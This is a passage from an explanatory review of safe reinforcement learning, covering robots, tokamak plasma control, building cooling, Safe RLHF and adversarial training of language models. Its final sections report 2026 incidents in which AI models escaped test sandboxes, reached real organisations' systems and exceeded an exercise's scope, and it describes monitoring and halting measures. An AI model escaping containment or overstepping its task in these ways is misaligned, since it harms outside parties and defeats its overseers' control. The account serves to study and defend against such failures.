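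One test used a frozen lake of 16 squares, with the holes in different places in the old and new tasks. Ordinary retraining mastered the new lake, but only 10% of its runs on the old lake stayed safe. Retraining with the method did equally well on the new lake and kept every run on the old one safe. The certificate covers only the old task. If that task is a simulation, the certificate applies to the real system only where the same actions are dangerous in both. It can guarantee that a retrained policy still avoids known hazards, but not that a real warehouse has no others.

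### Choosing which policies to try

Some teams accept real trials but choose them carefully. According to Tangri and Calliess, Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, a 2023 method by Hsu and colleagues, adds a realistic intermediate environment and a learned shield between the simulator and the real world. Laboratory testing can expose errors where accidents do less damage, but the laboratory may still differ from the deployment site.

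*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) builds a large collection of policies in simulation, each with a different result, such as a different resting place for a hockey puck. For each result, it keeps the policy with the best worst-case safety score across simulators with varied physics. The real robot then tries one policy at a time, and statistical models correct the simulated reward and safety scores after each trial.

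A policy can be tried only if its predicted safety score, minus κ standard deviations, is above the limit. If the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, κ = 2 keeps the risk of falling below the limit in each trial under about 2.3%. In one simulated task, a lander had to hover at 100 metres under unknown gravity without dropping below 40 metres. It hovered at about 200 metres on its first trial, then lower as the model's uncertainty shrank.

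On a physical robot arm that hit a puck across a table, the method had no violations in eight experiments of 15 trials each. When Kaushik and colleagues used the simulated safety scores without correcting them, they had 4.4 violations per experiment, even though each score was already the worst across several levels of friction. If every trial carried the same risk, 120 trials without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the risk was below about 2.5%. That may be acceptable for a puck that slides too close to the edge of a table, but not for a heavy robot near people.

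Tangri and Calliess suggest that Dejavu could test candidates from SPiDR, Sim-to-Lab-to-Real or SafeAPT before they act. SafeAPT's policies always give the same command in the same situation, and when motor commands are continuous, the old policy's records would almost never contain that exact command. A team would therefore have to add some randomness to the SafeAPT candidate's commands and then certify the randomised version.

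## What have systems in use relied on, and did the assumptions hold?

Learned controllers have run fusion experiments and cooled occupied buildings without a formal certificate of this kind. The fusion teams had good simulators. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes policies trained for TCV, a research machine in Lausanne. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes policies trained for DIII-D, a larger machine in San Diego. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent meant to cool two commercial sites more cheaply. Its engineers had no simulator that was accurate enough, so the agent learned on the running plant.

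| | TCV | DIII-D | Commercial cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Simulator with varied plasma properties | Simulator with varied plasma properties | Live plant, plus records from the old controller |
| Time between decisions | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.25 milliseconds | 5 minutes |
| Protection on the real system | Conventional controller until the handover | Short trials late in an experiment; conventional stabiliser available | Fixed limits, a filter and the building's own safety checks |
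| Measured result | Typical shape error of 0.75 cm | Average shape error below 1.2 cm in most tests | Energy use down 9% and 13% |

### Plasma control with a good simulator

Both fusion machines are tokamaks, ring-shaped vessels in which magnetic coils hold a hot, electrically charged gas (a plasma) away from the walls. The controller reads magnetic sensors and sets the coil voltages. It has little room for trial and error because small displacements of a stretched plasma grow quickly. In one TCV experiment, an error could nearly triple within about seven decisions.

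Degrave and colleagues used a targeted form of domain randomization, varying the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution within ranges based on past experiments. The simulator also included sensor noise, delays and errors in the power supplies. With 5,000 copies running in parallel, training usually took one to three days.

The engineers built safety into the reward. A simulated run ended with a large penalty if the policy broke an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil. It also ended if the plasma reached a condition in which the engineers knew their simulator was unreliable. They listed these conditions by hand, whereas SPiDR finds them by comparing simulators. They also discouraged coil currents close to zero, because the real power supplies sometimes got stuck there, so the policy learned to apply a higher voltage when reversing a current.

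On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control of all 19 coils to the learned policy, which ran without further tuning. The team considered a shape error of 2 centimetres acceptable, so the error of 0.75 centimetres was well within that limit. The same approach produced several harder shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about harm.

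TCV's archive of past experiments was a poor substitute for the simulator. Degrave and colleagues doubted that the records were varied enough, and a plasma shape that nobody has tried has few records or none. They also gave the policy no memory. Memory might remove small lasting errors, but they warned that a policy with memory could adapt too closely to the simulator. Memory had helped the policy on the real arm in the puck-pushing experiments, so its value may depend on how widely the simulators vary.

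A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. New experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

In the DIII-D tests, controllers held the plasma less accurately when conditions left the training range. One controller's training was based on an experiment with only short bursts of heating at 2 megawatts. On the real machine, it faced continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts, and the plasma strayed further from its target until the heating stopped. In another test with more heating than in the reference case, the controller kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues trained later controllers using measured temperature and density profiles, scaled by a random factor in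 each simulated run. With these controllers, changes in heating no longer visibly shifted the plasma's centre.

The team reduced the risk of disturbing other experiments by letting the learned controller take over near the end of a discharge. At first they also kept a conventional stabiliser running, and switching it off later made no visible difference. Each controller assumed a particular wiring between the power supplies and the coils. Operators sometimes change that wiring between discharges, but a technician can check it before the experiment starts, which is not true of many assumptions in this field.

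*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations of magnetic control by reinforcement learning on five tokamaks as of October 2026. Routine use is a further step, which *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) leaves to future work after reporting precise experiments on TCV with a related neural controller.

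A simulator can also show where a finished controller is likely to fail. Adishchev and colleagues tested their controller in 1,024 simulated start-ups of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. When the target current was below 300 kiloamperes, the controller reached the required type of plasma and held it to the end in about three quarters of cases. Above 300 kiloamperes, it did so in only 28%. They suspect that many of the requests it failed to meet were physically impossible. Operators could use these results to decide which requests to avoid, provided the simulator is accurate.

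For ITER, a much larger tokamak still under construction, simulation is the only source of training data. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a controller on a simulated ITER-sized plasma. They then changed the simulator's model of how heat escapes, along with its density and heating settings, and tested the controller without retraining it. It maintained control, but the result comes from a single training run and only from simulation.

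They also added a constant error to one sensor. The controller steered the reading back towards its target, as a feedback controller should. But if the sensor reads 20 megajoules too high, bringing the reading to its target leaves the plasma 20 megajoules short. Varying the physics in training does not remove this problem, so other instruments have to detect the faulty sensor.

### Cooling buildings without a simulator

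A large building's chiller plant cools water and pumps it to where people need cold air. Engineers can model such a plant, but this takes a lot of work, which is hard to justify for an older building. So Luo and colleagues trained their agent, BCOOLER, on data from two real plants, one on a university campus and the other serving a complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

The team began with less than a year of records from the existing rule-based controller. These were poor training data because the controller always did the same thing in the same situation. A network could predict energy use well while ignoring the controller's actions, and so be useless for choosing between them. The team wrote tests to catch this, such as checking that a half-degree change in a chiller's target temperature changed the predicted energy use by a plausible amount. They also came to prefer the agent's own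 data, which covered more kinds of action.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose settings as follows:

1. Generate about 100,000 combinations of settings that respect 59 fixed limits on the equipment.
2. Use a group of neural networks to predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limits for temperatures, flows and other readings.
3. Discard any combination for which the predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement between the networks, breaks a limit.
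4. Usually pick the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally favour an uncertain one in order to learn from it.
5. Send the choice to the building's management system, which runs its own safety checks and can change the command.

BCOOLER retrained its networks each day on all the data collected so far. In safe-exploration terms, it had a safety filter with a model learned from data, and a working controller that could take over. The filter resembles SOOPER's pessimistic cost estimate, since both become more cautious where networks disagree, but no theorem guaranteed its safety. Luo and colleagues could guarantee the fixed limits on settings, but the limits on readings held only if the predictions were right.

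The trial ran for three months at each site. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller alternated daily, and the comparison used hours with similar weather and demand. Energy savings were 9% at the campus and 13% at the mixed-use complex. BCOOLER kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers had to revise those limits during the trial.

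Learning on the live plant was acceptable because mistakes had mild effects that developed slowly. The building managers tolerated small violations, and people could step in between decisions. But data were scarce, since three months of control on alternating days gives only about 13,000 decisions, as many as the TCV policy makes in 1.3 seconds. The plant also changed during that time. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and recover it after cleaning, while temperature sensor readings drift and then jump when somebody recalibrates the sensors. Daily training helps the agent follow such changes, but only after they appear in the data.

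*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two field experiments, which is weaker evidence than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may have used a different technique. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's.

Robots, like the tokamak, usually run policies trained in a simulator, as the Go1 did in the SPiDR tests. For robots that handle objects, Kim and colleagues find limited evidence that safety measures built into the policy work, and weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of physical contact. Industrial robots must also meet safety standards such as ISO 10218, so their safety does not depend on the learned policy alone.

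### Language models with a safety budget

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and the CMDP applies there too. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, an action adds the next piece of text, and a rollout is a complete response. The reward is often a score from a second network, which is trained on people's comparisons of responses.

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, adds a separate cost (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). People compare pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harm. One network learns a reward *R*(*x*, *y*) for response *y* to prompt *x*, and another learns a cost *C*(*x*, *y*). The training problem is then

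$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le B,$$

and a Lagrange multiplier sets the price of harm, as it does for the warehouse robot. With separate judgements, nobody has to decide whether a useful but dangerous answer is better than a pointless refusal.

The method has the same weaknesses as any limit on average cost. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 training prompts try to obtain something harmful, a harmful answer has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01. A model that gives harmful answers to all ten still meets the budget. If hostile prompts later make up 10% of what users send, the same model's average cost is ten times its budget. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing everything, which meets any reasonable budget but makes the model useless. Training can also lead the model to produce harmful text that the cost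 network wrongly scores as safe, much as a policy exploits errors in a simulator.

### Why an attacker is cheap to train against

Instead of waiting for hostile prompts to turn up in the data, developers can train a second model to write them. If the attacker ν writes the prompts and the defender π answers, their game is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[C(x,y)\right].$$

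The attacker is rewarded when its prompt draws out a harmful answer, and the defender is rewarded for answering safely. Developers also include ordinary prompts and score the answers for helpfulness, which keeps the defender from refusing everything. They can update the two models in turn, as in adversarial training for control tasks. If 30 of the attacker's first 100 prompts succeed and only 5 do after the defender's next update, the attacker can gain more reward by finding new approaches.

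A defender trained against an attacker that repeats one kind of attack learns to resist little beyond that attack. Some policies trained against corrupted observations had this weakness, and language models could well share it, because people can phrase a harmful request in far more ways than a training run will cover.

A language model's rollouts do little damage during training. Fifty thousand hostile prompts produce text that only another program needs to read and nobody acts on, whereas many of an adversary's interventions on a robot could break something. Starting again takes no labour. The developers also don't need a simulator of the physical world, because the model writes the same kind of text in training and in use.

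Training a defender model against an attacker model is safe only if their output stays inside the training system. The attacker becomes skilled at defeating safeguards, so its developers have to keep it secure. Containment matters more if the defender can run programs or send messages, because a successful attack during training then produces an action, which is harmless only if it cannot reach anything real.

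### A sandbox is not quite a simulator

Language-model agents write code, use websites and operate other software. Developers can train such an agent in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from other systems. They can also give it simulated tools, such as a mail program that accepts messages but never delivers them. Either one serves as a simulator, since the agent can make mistakes and start again.

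A simulator and a sandbox protect the outside world differently. When the simulated warehouse robot hits a shelf, only numbers in a program change, and the robot cannot drive onto the real floor. A command in a sandbox runs on a real computer, and only the boundary around that computer keeps the command's effects inside. A simulated mail program is closer to the robot's simulator because no real mail service is behind it, but it may behave differently from the real thing, so the sim-to-real gap returns.

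The agent's ability also matters more here, because an agent that gets better at finding flaws in software may also get better at finding flaws in its sandbox. A better driving policy, by contrast, does not make a warehouse simulator less secure. If leaving the sandbox helps with the task, reward alone gives the agent no reason to stay inside.

### The isolation failures of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days after the disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

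Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. All four happened during evaluations of the models' hacking ability, not during training. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

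The assumption of isolation had also removed other protections. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. Telling a model that nothing around it is real also gives it less reason to be cautious. Few other protections therefore remained when the isolation failed. The cooling plants, by contrast, had limits, a filter and the building's own checks, so one wrong prediction did not leave the equipment unprotected.

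Anthropic's first search for the failures covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. A wider search covered roughly 481 million, including some from reinforcement learning environments. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about training, although the first search shows that an automated review can miss cases.

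In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, so the exercise did not assume isolation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests. Better containment would have prevented the harm, but the model's conduct was also a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident to a failure of operational security and to the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

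### What changed in training

In August, these failures led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and attacked its own research environments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller runs then resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

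A second pause followed when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explains that these models are now trained without live internet access and use a stored copy of the web instead.

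Training an agent on stored web pages instead of live sites is like training a controller in a simulator instead of on the live plant, and it has a similar drawback. The agent can learn from a stored page what a website looked like, but not what happens after it submits a form that the copy does not support. It may therefore encounter changing pages and real consequences for the first time after training, when developers have less chance to correct it.

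OpenAI has also stopped relying on the boundary alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolated environments could not by themselves contain highly capable models. Monitoring now stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Whether that is fast enough depends on the system. It would usually stop a cooling agent before its next decision, since the agent makes one every five minutes, but a software agent may run several commands in 35 seconds.

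OpenAI has begun to ask for evidence before training as well as before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models, whose behaviour changes as they become more capable.

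OpenAI's strongest models now continually test the sandbox's containment. They are a riskier adversary than one that only writes hostile prompts, because a successful attempt could reach real systems unless there is a second barrier behind the sandbox.
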